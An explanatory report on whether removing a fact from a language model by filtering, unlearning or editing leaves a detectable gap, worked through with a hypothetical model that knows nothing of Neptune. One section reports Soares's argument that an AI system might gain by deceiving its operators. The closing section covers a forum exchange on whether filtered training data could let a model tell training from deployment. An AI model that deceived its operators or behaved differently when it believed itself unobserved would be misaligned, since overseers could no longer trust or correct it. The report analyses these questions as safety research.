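# Does Removing Knowledge from an AI Model Leave a Detectable Gap?

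## What does removing knowledge from a language model mean?

Removing knowledge from a language model means keeping a chosen fact or subject, called the *target*, out of a model that is otherwise as knowledgeable as its developer can make it. A language model is a neural network that computes likely continuations of a text; chatbots such as ChatGPT run on one. Developers train these models on enormous collections of text, some of which is private, copyrighted or dangerous. A developer can leave the target out of the training text or try to delete it from the model after training. Either way, the model keeps nearly everything else it learned, including much that relates to the target and may point to what is missing.

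### How a model comes to hold a fact

A language model learns facts because they help it predict text; nobody enters them directly. In training, the model receives a stretch of text and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). An algorithm then adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, so that the actual next token would have received a higher probability. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that the more often a fact occurs in the training text, the more likely the model is to recall it.

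In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a small model on invented biographies and tracked how it learned the facts in them. Each person had a name and six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. The researchers tested the model on wordings that had not appeared in its training data for that person, so it could not answer correctly by repeating a memorised sentence. The model first learned general statistics, such as which cities were common birthplaces. Its performance then stalled while the internal circuits for looking up a person formed, and the stall lasted longer when there were more people to learn. The model learned where each person was born only after this stall.

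The same paper distinguishes knowledge from memorisation. A model that knows Paris is the capital of France can use the fact in any wording, whereas a model that has only memorised "Paris is the capital of France" can just repeat the sentence. Deleting the memorised sentence does not necessarily delete the fact. The paper also reports that as soon as the model had learned facts about individuals, it began to give overconfident answers about people who were not in its training data. Missing knowledge is therefore harder to spot, because a model that lacks a fact often gives a fluent wrong answer.

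The comparison with a database fails in other ways too. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, describe factual knowledge as distributed over billions of opaque parameters, which makes any single fact hard to inspect or update. A database row linking A to B can also be looked up from either side, but a model may learn the link in only one direction. *The Future of Facts* (2026), summarising earlier experiments, notes that fine-tuning a model (training it further on a smaller set of texts) on "A is B" does not teach it "B is A".

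Researchers often say that a model has a *world model*, but they disagree about what the phrase requires. The idea goes back to the psychologist Kenneth Craik, who suggested in 1943 that an organism carries a small-scale model of reality in its head and uses it to try out actions. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, propose a strict test. A simple function must be able to recover a simplified state of the world from the network's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an output), and no equally simple function can recover that state directly from the input. Their example is a robot vacuum cleaner whose activations give its position on a floor plan. They would not say that a program has a model of tic-tac-toe if it predicts every position from a lookup table, even though its predictions are always right.

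Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* describes the sceptical view that today's language models hold "bags of heuristics", rules of thumb that do not add up to a consistent whole. As evidence, it cites a model that gave nearly perfect directions around Manhattan but whose performance collapsed when researchers blocked 1% of the streets.

Here, "world model" can be used more loosely to mean a large set of linked expectations, in which what the language model has learned about one thing affects what it predicts about another. The sceptics' point then becomes one of degree. It still matters, because a missing piece would presumably show up in fewer places in a patchwork of rules than in a coherent map.

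### A model without Neptune

Suppose a developer removes knowledge of Neptune from a language model but leaves the rest of astronomy in place. Astronomers once lacked this knowledge too, and they could tell that their picture of the solar system had a fault because Uranus moved irregularly. Urbain Le Verrier calculated Neptune's position from those irregularities, and Johann Galle used the calculation to find the planet at the Berlin Observatory in September 1846.

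No developer has a reason to hide a planet. The real motives are mostly these:

- **Privacy.** European data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Machine-learning researchers often take this right to cover trained models as well as databases, a reading that Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, describe as still open to debate.
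- **Copyright.** A rights holder may object to a model that can reproduce a text or draw Spiderman.
- **Dangerous knowledge.** Examples are routes for making chemical or biological weapons, and ways of breaking into computer systems.
- **Conduct.** A developer may want to change how a model behaves by changing what it knows. Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, discuss removing a model's knowledge of its own situation, such as facts about its makers and its training, since a model with the wrong goals could exploit them.

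Barez and colleagues think privacy is the most workable of these aims, because it concerns identifiable pieces of data. They doubt that targeted removal can reliably correct a model's values, which they think emerge from its knowledge as a whole.

### Three routes to removal

**Data filtering** leaves text about the target out of the training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) uses keyword-style rules and trained classifiers to find and drop documents related to biological threats. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) filters single tokens instead, so that a mostly harmless document can stay in, and tests this by removing medical knowledge. Commercial developers also filter data. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated removal of sexual content and sensitive personal data from the whole training corpus. In the Neptune case, a document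 filter would discard any page with much about Neptune, including some good pages on Uranus. A token filter would keep those pages and cut only the words about Neptune, which preserves more astronomy, including more facts that hint at the missing planet.

**Unlearning** changes a trained model so that it no longer knows or states the target. The developer collects a forget set, D_f, of texts about the target and a retain set, D_r, of texts on which the model should go on performing well. As Chen, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, write it, the task is then to find parameters θ that minimise

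ℓ_f(θ; D_f) + γ ℓ_r(θ; D_r),

where the first term is low when the model has forgotten the target, the second is low when it still does well on the retain set, and γ sets the balance between them. Methods differ mainly in the first term. Gradient ascent runs the ordinary training step backwards on the forget set. Representation misdirection pushes the model's internal activations towards random noise whenever it processes text about the target. Barez and colleagues also describe fine-tuning on altered text, as in an experiment whose authors swapped every name in the Harry Potter books for a neutral counterpart.

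The word "unlearning" can be misleading. Bogen and colleagues point out that most unlearning methods for generative models only make certain outputs less likely, and have little to do with removing information.

**Editing** changes a single fact. *RIPPLECOT* (2024) writes a fact as a triplet of subject, relation and object, (s, r, o), and an edit as the replacement of o with a new object o*, such as changing someone's nationality from "American" to "British". An edit therefore always supplies a new object. To edit Neptune out, the developer would have to name another planet as the Sun's outermost, presumably Uranus, and then deal with every other fact that depends on that answer. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) found that prominent editing methods often fail to carry a change through to related facts.

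Researchers usually judge unlearning against a *retrained baseline*, a model trained from scratch without the target's data, because it shows how a model behaves when it has never learned from that data. Training one is often too expensive to be practical, which is why cheaper unlearning methods exist. A filtered model is itself a retrained baseline, provided that the filter caught all of the target's data.

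That proviso requires someone to decide which data belong to the target. Bogen and colleagues ask, for example, whether removing Spiderman includes removing photographs of people in Spiderman costumes. For Neptune, the hard case is the old observations of Uranus. They don't mention Neptune and are part of the astronomy that was supposed to stay, but Le Verrier used them to find the planet. The Neptune baseline, as meant here, keeps these observations.

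### Residue, method trace and gap

People who say that a removal "left something behind" can mean quite different things.

*Residue* is information about the target that remains in a model's weights (its parameters) after an attempted removal. In *Do LLMs Really Forget?*, Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues (2026) tested models that were supposed to have unlearned a set of news articles. They asked what year Paul O'Grady had hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish. The correct answer is 2005, but models treated with three different unlearning methods answered 2004, 2001 and 2000. The researchers had also trained a small decoder to turn the activations of an earlier layer into text, and it produced 2005 in all three cases. The unlearning methods had changed the models' answers without removing the year. Filtering can also leave residue if it misses some documents about the target.

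A *method trace* is a mark left by the removal procedure that a retrained baseline would not show. For example, Chen and colleagues asked Yi-34B, an openly available model, a question about a plague attack after unlearning by representation misdirection. It produced broken fragments and the word "Answer" several times in a row, whereas the original model had answered in ordinary prose. A model that had never read about the subject would probably have written ordinary prose too, perhaps with a wrong answer. The garbled output shows that someone has tampered with the model's knowledge of this subject, but not what the model used to know.

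A *gap* is a mark left by the absence of the target itself, and even a retrained baseline would show it. If the Neptune filter worked perfectly, the new model would have seen no description of the planet, so it would have no residue. It would also have no method trace, because no one altered it after training. But it would still have read that Uranus strayed from the path astronomers had computed for it, an effect whose cause is nowhere in its training data. *Connecting the Dots*, by Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, raises the general worry that censoring explicit information can leave implicit information scattered across many training documents.

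The rest of this report is about the gap. It covers residue and method traces mainly because they are easy to mistake for a gap. If a model suddenly produces the target after unlearning, it may have worked the target out from what it retained, or it may never have lost it. An experiment that cannot distinguish between these possibilities is not evidence about gaps. The retrained baseline is the natural check, because if it lacks a mark found in the unlearned model, the absence of the knowledge alone cannot explain that mark.

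### Who might find a gap, and how much of it

*Noticing* is telling that something is missing, *locating* is telling where, and *reconstructing* is working out what it was. In the Neptune case, an observer notices by realising that the retained knowledge does not fully explain Uranus's orbit, locates by concluding that the cause lies beyond Uranus, and reconstructs by inferring an unknown planet and its rough position in the sky. Le Verrier did all three, but he knew the problem was unsolved, and Galle could check the result with a telescope.

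Noticing a gap and reconstructing what was removed can each happen without the other. An observer might sense that an account is incomplete but be unable to work out what is missing. Barez and colleagues warn that models may rebuild a removed capability by recombining harmless knowledge that they kept, and this process does not require the model to detect that anything was removed.

Detecting a gap also depends heavily on what the observer can compare the model with. The developer or an auditor is typically best placed, because they can compare the altered model with its original. Chen and colleagues trained their detector on the outputs of both models. After data filtering, there may be no original, unless the developer also trained an unfiltered twin, as in *Deep Ignorance*. Someone with only the altered model, such as anyone who downloads it, must judge its oddities against general knowledge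 of the world. They can ask the model for a list of planets and notice that Neptune is missing because they already know about Neptune, but this method doesn't work for a target they don't know.

The remaining observer is the model itself, which has no copy of the original model or independent source to check against unless someone supplies one. It might be capable of *out-of-context reasoning*, which means drawing a conclusion from facts that it learned in training and that are not in the prompt. The network combines these facts internally, during training or while it computes an answer, and not in written steps.

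Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, illustrates this with the question of who won the Nobel Prize for literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. A model that answers "Camilo José Cela" without first writing down 1989 has presumably combined two facts internally, since it is unlikely to have memorised that pairing. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) traces the term to 2023 experiments in which researchers fine-tuned a model on descriptions of a fictional chatbot, Pangolin, that speaks German. When prompted as Pangolin, the model replied in German. The Neptune model's task would be harder, because no sentence in its training data names what it would need to infer.

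## Why would removing one fact mark the others?

Removing a fact can leave a mark only if some of the remaining facts depend on it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI risk, described this dependence in *Entangled Truths, Contagious Lies* (2008), an essay about lying. A man falsely says that he was away on a business trip. When a friend asks what it was about, he says it was a confidential negotiation with a major client, and now he has to keep the friend from phoning his boss. Yudkowsky argues that a lie is connected to more facts than the liar can foresee. He imagines telling a geologist that a pebble came from a particular beach, when the geologist can see at once that it is the wrong kind of rock.

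In *What is Evidence?*, Yudkowsky explains that one thing is evidence about another only if it happens differently depending on the other's state. Light reflected from an untied shoelace is evidence that the lace is untied, because a tied lace would have reflected it differently. A machine that beeps at every lottery number, winning or losing, gives no evidence about which ticket to choose.

Yudkowsky thinks a fact can reveal some other facts, but not all of them. His essay on lies opens with a line from a science-fiction novel in which a competent mind could reconstruct a whole universe from one object in it. He disagrees, because a pebble doesn't specify the Earth's continents and countries when other planets could have produced the same pebble. He does think that a mind could work out the laws of physics from it. A reader's comment on the essay disputes this, since electromagnetic forces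 hold a pebble together, and gravity is so weak at that scale that much the same pebble could exist under a different law of gravity. The objection seems right, and it would matter in the Neptune case, where Le Verrier needed the law of gravity to infer a new planet from Uranus's motion.

Some links are also far too weak to use. The gravity of a penny on Earth accelerates the Moon by only about 4.5 × 10⁻³¹ metres per second squared, so no astronomer could tell by observing the Moon whether the penny had landed heads or tails.

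Yudkowsky adds that staying silent carries less of this risk than lying, and data filtering is closer to silence. A developer who leaves Neptune out of the training data asserts nothing that the orbit of Uranus could contradict. But editing the model to represent Uranus as the outermost planet is a lie in Yudkowsky's sense, and any related fact might expose it.

### The shadows at Alexandria and Syene

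Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, applied the idea to AI systems in *Truth and Advantage* (2023). He was responding to a draft of Holden Karnofsky's *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, and his concern was that an AI system could often reach its goals more easily by deceiving the people who run it. Soares thinks a developer can make this untrue, keep the system from noticing it, or keep the system from acting on it. He doubts that a system can be kept from noticing, and to show why, he imagines a developer who wants an AI not to realise that the Earth is round.

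At first, a developer can easily make a weak system believe the Earth is flat by training it on the writings of flat-Earthers. But as the system learns more, it picks up facts that the developer never connected with the shape of the Earth. Soares's example is the pair of shadows that Eratosthenes used to measure the Earth in about 240 BC. According to Alan Chodos's *June, ca. 240 B.C. Eratosthenes Measures the Earth*, written for the American Physical Society, the Sun stood directly over a well at Syene, in southern Egypt, at noon on the summer solstice. At the same hour, a stick in Alexandria cast a shadow at an angle of about 7.2 degrees, a fiftieth of a full circle. Surveyors put the distance between the cities at 5,000 stadia, so the Earth's circumference came to 50 × 5,000 = 250,000 stadia. That is between about 24,000 and 29,000 miles, depending on the length of a stadium, and the modern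 figure is about 24,900 miles.

The developer can't respond by training away trigonometry, since the system needs it for other work. Soares also rejects the idea of watching for early signs of the forbidden belief and training against those, because there may not be any. Training changes a network in small steps, but he argues that these need not make the system slightly confident that the Earth is round before it becomes very confident. The steps may all go into other things, such as a rough grasp of trigonometry, an understanding of shadows, a map with both cities on it and an ability to combine tools from different fields. None of these is a belief about the Earth's shape, but once they are all in place, the system can put them together in one go.

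That shows the effect is possible, but Soares cites no model in which it has happened. Zucchet and colleagues observed a stall during which circuits formed before performance improved, but this is at most loosely similar, because their model's training data contained the facts all along.

Finally, Soares argues that blocking one route to the truth leaves others open, and the history supports this. Chodos recounts that about a century before Eratosthenes, Aristotle listed several signs of a round Earth: ships disappear hull first over the horizon, the Earth casts a round shadow on the Moon during a lunar eclipse, and travellers see different constellations at different latitudes. A developer who deleted every mention of Syene would still have to deal with this other evidence.

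Soares's argument therefore has three premises, and it fails for any target that breaks one of them:

- Facts have links to one another, and enough of these links survive the removal.
- General tools of reasoning are enough to follow the links.
- The developer cannot take those tools away without ruining the model.

### Facts that nothing else settles

Links between facts are common, but some facts have almost none. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) distinguishes systematic facts, which follow from rules (572 is less than 120,523), from arbitrary ones, which usually cannot be determined from other data (Alexa Wilkins had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday). If a developer removed the only sentence about her lunch, a model could guess that she had a sandwich, as many people do, but it would have no way to determine what she actually ate.

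Kalai and Vempala also use the Good–Turing estimate, a statistical result that shows how someone can know that facts are missing without knowing any of them. If a training set is a random sample of arbitrary facts, the share of the sample made up of facts that appear exactly once is a good estimate of the chance that the next fact drawn would be new. If that share is half, the next fact has about a 50% chance of being new. However, the estimate concerns facts that the sample missed by chance, not facts that a developer removed deliberately.

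### Two shadows also fit a flat Earth

Soares writes as if the shadows would give the system both the roundness of the Earth and its size. But Eratosthenes did not learn from them that the Earth is round. Most Greeks already believed it, and he took it for granted, along with a Sun so distant that its rays arrive parallel. Without those assumptions, the shadows have another explanation, in which the Earth is flat and the Sun is close. NMSR's *Height of Sun FE* (2026), a critique of flat-Earth arguments, describes how flat-Earthers use Eratosthenes's own observations to calculate the height of the Sun. If the Sun is directly above Syene at height h, then

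tan 7.2° = 5,000 / h,

which gives h ≈ 39,600 stadia, or roughly 4,000 miles.

People have made this kind of inference. Christopher Cullen's *A Chinese Eratosthenes of the Flat Earth* (1976) examines a method in the *Huainanzi*, a Chinese compendium of about 120 BC, for using shadows to find the Sun's height above a flat Earth. The astrophysicist Fang Lizhi (1991) writes that Chinese measurements of the Sun's angle were as accurate as Greek ones. The astronomers who made them concluded that the land was somewhat curved but floated in a flat ocean, and never used the measurements to calculate the Earth's radius.

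More measurements would show whether the Earth is round or flat. On a round Earth with a distant Sun, the angle of the shadow grows in proportion to the distance from Syene, so it would be 28.8 degrees in a city 20,000 stadia to the north. On a flat Earth with a Sun 39,600 stadia up, it would be about 26.8 degrees. A model could use trigonometry to interpret that measurement but not to obtain it, so whether the model can reach the truth depends on which observations the developer has left in.

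A computational physicist who writes as titotal makes the same case more generally in *could a superintelligence deduce general relativity*, arguing that no amount of intelligence can make up for observations that don't suit the question. Yudkowsky once suggested that a superintelligence would be considering general relativity by the third video frame of a falling apple. titotal replies that two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of around 2 × 10⁻¹² newtons, while a gentle breeze pushes on each with about 0.02 newtons, ten billion times as much. A video of falling apples is also consistent with the camera being on board an accelerating spaceship.

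This is a good reply to Yudkowsky's claim about the apple, but a weaker one to Soares. A language model is trained on a large part of what people have written, including the results of experiments designed to distinguish between explanations. titotal accepts that a real system would have far more evidence than three frames. How well current models combine this information is an empirical question.

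### Taking away the tools

Removing trigonometry, at least, would plausibly ruin the model, since navigation, engineering and computer graphics all use it. Soares offers no test of this, and he allows an exception for a system so narrow that it hardly needs to draw conclusions from hints.

A developer could also remove the facts that lead to the target and keep the methods for reasoning from them, for example by removing facts about shadows but keeping trigonometry. This does less harm to the model's reasoning, but it removes other knowledge, and the developer has to find all the facts from which the target follows.

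Yudkowsky's *Dark Side Epistemology* describes how people protect a false belief. They first misstate particular facts, then the general laws that connect those facts, and finally reject the rules of reasoning, such as the rule that beliefs need evidence. Each step causes more errors than the last. In the Neptune case, a developer who altered the law of gravity to account for Uranus would give the model wrong answers about every other planet.

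All this assumes that the developer is trying to hide something. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, has replied that filtering does not amount to hiding.

### When the absence is itself evidence

Soares's argument is mainly about reconstruction. Eratosthenes measured the Earth without needing to suspect that anyone had concealed its size. Claiming that there is a gap means also claiming that what remains shows something is missing. Information theory provides a way to state the two claims separately.

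Let F be the target, R everything the model retains, and M the event that someone removed something. The entropy H(F) measures, in bits, how uncertain an observer is about F before looking at R. H(F|R) is the average uncertainty that remains afterwards. The mutual information between F and R, in the standard definition that Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) give in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, is the difference:

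I(F;R) = H(F) − H(F|R).

If R is no help, this is zero. If R settles the matter completely, it equals H(F). Recovering the target depends on I(F;R), whereas noticing a removal depends on a different quantity:

I(M;R) = H(M) − H(M|R).

A contact list might have an entry with a name and a city but a blank where the phone number should be. If all ten-digit numbers are equally likely, H(F) is about 33 bits. The city may reveal the three-digit area code, which accounts for about 10 of those bits, but nothing in the list helps with the other 23.

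Noticing is a separate calculation. Suppose the observer starts with a 5% suspicion that someone has deleted this number, and knows that 1% of untouched entries are blank anyway, because the owner never had the number. By Bayes' rule, seeing the blank raises the suspicion to

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01) ≈ 84%.

If 30% of untouched entries are blank, seeing a blank entry raises the probability of removal to only about 15%. The mutual information between blankness and removal, I(M;R), falls from 0.25 to 0.08 bits, out of a possible 0.29. An absence is evidence of removal only to the extent that the observer expected to find something there, and Soares's argument gives no reason for that expectation.

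Several facts together can also have mutual information with a target when none of them has any alone. A comment on *What is Evidence?* gives the example of someone who promises to build a monument on the Moon if two cards dealt face down from a shuffled pack have the same colour. Turning over one card leaves the chance of a monument at 25/51, but turning over both shows whether the colours match. Similarly, a developer who checks training documents one at a time could pass every one and still leave the target recoverable from the whole set.

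The standard definition is seriously limited because it assumes an observer with unlimited computing power. Xu and colleagues give the example of an enemy's encrypted messages, which have high mutual information with the enemy's plans even if nobody can decrypt them. They therefore restrict the observer to a family V of prediction methods and define H_V(F|R) as the lowest average error that any method in V can achieve, where error is the negative logarithm of the probability the method assigns to the right answer. Adding methods to V can lower this figure but never raise it. This makes Soares's worry precise, because a more capable model can get more out of the same R.

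The data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, states that no computation on R can increase its mutual information with F. No observer, however intelligent, can therefore recover the missing 23 bits from the contact list alone. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) similarly distinguishes between the structure that an observer with limited computing power can extract from data and the randomness that it cannot predict.

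### Noticing without reconstructing, and the reverse

Because I(F;R) and I(M;R) can vary separately, a missing fact can fall into any of four cells:

| | What remains is enough to reconstruct the fact | What remains is not enough |
|---|---|---|
| **An observer can notice that something is missing** | Neptune, if the observations of Uranus stay in | A blank phone number in a contact list |
| **An observer cannot notice** | A provable theorem that nobody mentions | A stranger's lunch |

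The theorem is recoverable because it follows from axioms the model still has. An observer with unlimited computing power would have no uncertainty about it, so H(F|R) = 0, though a real mathematician might search for the proof for years. But nobody would notice that the theorem was missing, because most provable statements have never appeared in print, and the remaining mathematics looks the same whether someone deleted this one or no one ever wrote it down. A model could even restore the theorem by proving it later and still not learn that it had been removed.

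A model might infer from the observations of Uranus that there is a planet in roughly the right place, but it could not calculate the name "Neptune", which astronomers chose. A single target such as Neptune can therefore include facts that belong in different cells of the table.

A model whose knowledge of Neptune had been removed could notice that Uranus's motion has an unexplained cause, but the motion alone wouldn't show whether a developer had removed the explanation or humanity had yet to find it. Astronomers in 1845 faced the same irregularities, and no one had removed anything from their books. A model that had also read about space telescopes would have more reason to suspect a removal, since it would be odd for astronomers with such instruments to have left the puzzle unsolved.

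### Which targets are exposed

The argument is strongest for facts that explain or constrain many others, such as a physical mechanism or a regularity in how people behave. Soares's own target is one of these. Histories, novels and news reports are full of people who gained by deceiving those in charge of them, and a developer could hardly remove every example and still have a model that understands people.

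Most private facts are hard to infer from other facts. A phone number follows from almost nothing else, so there is little risk of reconstructing it once it is really gone, although an otherwise complete profile may show that it is missing. Copyrighted text is similar, since no one can derive the text of a novel from the rest of literature. Dangerous knowledge probably varies. General chemistry narrows down what could work, but a detail that someone found by trial and error may have no other support in the training data.

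A developer can easily misjudge whether a target fact is linked to others. In *Dark Side Epistemology*, Yudkowsky warns that a truth that looks arbitrary to one person may have a dozen links to other facts that someone more knowledgeable can see. He made the opposite mistake in his own example. He supposed that a geologist could tell a driveway pebble from a beach pebble, but a geologist wrote in to say that most driveway pebbles come from beaches.

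## What marks would a missing fact leave?

When a developer removes a fact, other texts may still contain its name, a citation of its source, a count that includes it, or a description of its effects. Some of these leftovers reveal only that something is missing, while others let an observer calculate what it was.

The Neptune model, which nobody has built, can illustrate all of these marks. Most would appear only if the developer removed the descriptions of the planet but missed some mentions of it. A few would appear even if the word "Neptune" were nowhere in the training text.

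### Names with nothing behind them

Astronomers use the term "trans-Neptunian object" for Pluto and the other small bodies that orbit the Sun beyond Neptune. If the term stays in the training text after the description of Neptune has been removed, it is a *dangling reference*, a mention of something that the text no longer describes. A model that has learned what "trans-" means could infer from the term alone that something called Neptune exists. To locate Neptune, the model would also need data on orbits. Astronomers call similar bodies nearer the Sun "centaurs", and Neptune's average distance from the Sun, about 30 times the Earth's, separates the two groups. A model trained on descriptions of enough orbits could find that distance even if the text didn't say that Neptune orbits there.

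The element neptunium is a weaker hint. It comes between uranium and plutonium in the periodic table, and the three are named after Uranus, Neptune and Pluto, in order of distance from the Sun. A model that knew where the other two names came from might guess that neptunium was named after a body between Uranus and Pluto. It could not be sure that this body was a planet, since cerium and palladium are named after the asteroids Ceres and Pallas.

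A name can also lose its explanation without anyone noticing. The retained text would describe Neptune, the Roman god of the sea, at length, so a model might connect neptunium with the god and detect nothing odd.

A dangling name most reliably reveals the name itself, whereas no one could have calculated Neptune's name from the motion of Uranus. The name may be all an outside observer needs, because they can look up the rest with a search engine.

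### Citations without contents

On 31 August 1846, a few weeks before Galle found Neptune, Le Verrier presented a paper to the French Academy of Sciences. Its title translates as "On the planet that produces the anomalies observed in the motion of Uranus". If the developer deletes the paper but leaves its title in the reference list of a history of astronomy, anyone who reads the title learns that another planet exists and disturbs Uranus. A keyword filter would probably miss the title, because the planet had no name yet.

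Few titles reveal this much, but authors often add a few words about what a paper found when they cite it, and these remarks accumulate. The corpus behind *Citance-Contextualized Summarization of Scientific Papers* (2023) contains 4.6 million citing sentences from about 537,000 computer science papers, averaging 31 tokens each. Researchers use such sentences to build automatic summarisers. *Overview and Results* (2019), a report on a shared task for these systems, treats the sentences citing a paper as a summary of it by the research community.

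Divoli, Nakov and Hearst (2012), in *Do Peers See More in a Paper Than Its Authors?*, tested how well citing sentences summarize a paper by comparing them with its abstract. They took 104 papers on how molecules interact in cells and 11,199 sentences citing them, and used a program to label the biomedical concepts in both. For most types of concept, the citing sentences contained about 75–80% of those in the abstracts. The researchers also labelled six of the papers by hand and found every concept from those six abstracts in at least one citing sentence, although for some concepts they had to look beyond their original sample. Overall, the citing sentences covered most of the abstract and added 20% more concepts.

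One of their examples is a paper on CDC6, a protein that cells need to copy their DNA. Its abstract reports that the human version is in the cell's nucleus before copying starts and moves out during copying, and that phosphorylation (the attachment of phosphate groups) controls this move. One sentence citing the paper describes the protein leaving the nucleus after phosphorylation, once copying has begun. A model could learn the paper's main result from that sentence without seeing the paper itself.

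The percentages probably overstate the leak, however. Two texts can mention CDC6, the nucleus and phosphorylation but make different claims about them, and Divoli and colleagues left the comparison of whole statements to future work. Much of the additional material also came from sentences that cite several papers, so some of the concepts may belong to the other papers. Sentences citing only the target paper contained far fewer concepts, though a larger share of those concepts matched the abstract.

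In 2008, Elkiss and colleagues compared the wording of abstracts and citing sentences for 2,497 biomedical papers. They scored similarity from 0, for no words in common, to 1, for the same words. An abstract and the sentences citing it averaged 0.08, against 0.009 for an abstract and the sentences citing a randomly chosen other paper. The 0.08 is low partly because the measure misses synonyms, so two sentences can state the same fact and score zero. According to *Generating Extractive Summaries of Scientific Paradigms* (2014), they also found that the sentences citing a paper resembled one another more than the sentences of its abstract did, which suggests that citing sentences concentrate on a few points. A small check on 66 papers from computing conferences gave the opposite result. Even so, the team concluded that citing sentences may be a good substitute when a paper has no abstract,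 according to the review *A Decade of In-text Citation Analysis based on Natural Language Processing* (2020).

An observer can therefore use a citation without contents to notice and locate a missing paper almost at once, since the citation usually includes an author and a date. How much of the paper they can reconstruct depends on how often others have cited it. The 104 papers in the larger comparison averaged about 108 citing sentences each. If those sentences were as long as citing sentences in computer science, each paper would have over 3,000 tokens of commentary, many times the length of an abstract. New papers are harder to reconstruct, because citing sentences build up most of their overlap with the abstract over the first couple of years and add further concepts every year after that.

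Citing sentences mentioned experimental methods proportionally more often than abstracts did, so a developer who deletes a dangerous paper to hide its method may find that other papers still name the method. But a 31-token sentence that names a technique contains far less detail than instructions for carrying it out, and none of these comparisons tested whether anyone could recover a procedure.

### A book that survives in its refutation

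The Greek philosopher Celsus wrote an attack on Christianity, *The True Word*, in the 170s. No copy survives. Some seventy years later, the Christian theologian Origen of Alexandria wrote a long reply, *Against Celsus*, which quoted the book extensively. Historians know from these quotations that Celsus accused Jesus of working miracles by black magic and of plagiarising Plato, and that he regarded Christians as a danger to the Roman Empire.

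Historians generally think Origen's quotations are accurate and preserve much of the book, but nobody can say exactly how much because the original doesn't survive. Divoli and colleagues could calculate a percentage because they had the abstracts.

*Against Celsus* is also the main source for another lost book, the *Dialogue of Jason and Papiscus*, which Celsus had mentioned scornfully and Origen defended. From this exchange we know that the speakers are a Christian and a Jew, that they argue about prophecies in the Jewish scriptures, and that Origen thought the book might help simple believers but would not impress the more intelligent. Hardly any of the dialogue itself can be reconstructed, because Origen only needed to describe it, whereas he quoted Celsus at length to refute him line by line.

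A developer who filtered out an extremist manifesto but kept the articles rebutting it would face the same problem. A rebuttal that quotes the manifesto fairly and at length preserves more of it than one that dismisses it in a paragraph.

### Numbers that do not add up

The retained text may still give the number of planets as eight while describing only seven. An observer who counts them will notice that one is missing and can use ordinal numbers to locate it. Writers often call Uranus the seventh planet from the Sun, and the other six planets described fill the first six places, so the missing one must be the eighth, beyond Uranus.

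Pluto makes this mismatch easy to overlook. Astronomers counted it as a planet until 2006, so plenty of older text lists it as one. A model that added Pluto to its list would reach eight, with no sign that a planet was missing unless it had also learned that writers who include Pluto give the total as nine.

A total can reveal much more than a count. The eight planets together have about 447 times the mass of the Earth, and the seven described planets have about 430 times. The difference, about 17 Earth masses, is the correct mass of the missing planet. Similarly, anyone who knows a company's total wage bill and all but one of its salaries can calculate the deleted one.

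### A moon that orbits nothing

Triton is Neptune's largest moon. If the developer removes Neptune but not Triton, the model is left with a moon that has no planet to orbit. The definition of a moon is enough to reveal the gap. If the text also gives Triton's distance from the Sun, the model can infer roughly how far out the missing planet is, because a moon stays close to the planet it orbits.

Triton's orbit then gives the planet's mass. According to Newton's form of Kepler's third law, a small moon at distance a that takes time T to complete an orbit must be circling a mass of

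M = 4π²a³ / (GT²),

where G is the gravitational constant. Triton's distance is about 354,800 kilometres and its period is 5.877 days, so M ≈ 1.02 × 10²⁶ kilograms, again about 17 times the mass of the Earth. Astronomers once did this calculation themselves. William Lassell discovered Triton seventeen days after Galle found Neptune, and observations of the moon gave them a way to weigh the planet.

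Some consequences of a missing fact reveal less about it than others. If a model didn't know about Neptune and had read only that the Voyager 2 spacecraft continued past Uranus and sent back close-up pictures in 1989, it could infer that there was something out there to photograph, but not its mass.

A document filter would probably remove pages about Triton, since almost all of them mention Neptune. A token filter could easily cut Neptune's name but leave Triton's distance and orbital period.

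### Regions that are too thin

A model's knowledge of one topic might also be unusually sparse. If texts about space missions, astrology and the history of science often mentioned Neptune but never described it, the model would connect the word with many subjects but learn very little about the planet. It would learn much more about Uranus, which people write about in similar contexts.

This idea came up in the comments on Roman Leventov's post *How evolutionary lineages of LLMs can plan their own future* on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI risk. Leventov argued in the post that language models could form beliefs about their own future from what people write about them online. A commenter asked whether AI companies should therefore leave text about AI systems out of the training data. Leventov saw the appeal and had considered proposing that they exclude LessWrong and its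 sister site, the Alignment Forum. But OpenAI planned to use AI systems for AI safety research, and he worried that those systems would need to know the subject.

The commenter then raised the problem that filtering might let a model distinguish training from deployment. Leventov asked whether this meant the model would detect that some forums "are referenced elsewhere in the training corpus" but are conspicuously absent from it. He suggested that the absence might be detectable because the features for those forums would be relatively isolated (a feature is a pattern in the network's activations that corresponds to a concept). Fine-tuning on the forum posts might later add the missing connections. But he still did not see how this would let the network distinguish training from deployment.

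His doubt seems right. If the developer never adds the posts, the model lacks knowledge of the forums both at the end of training and in use, so their absence can't distinguish the two. If the developer does add them, the change shows at most that the model has gone through a further stage of training. The exchange doesn't rule out a more modest conclusion that a model might draw, that someone had left the forums out.

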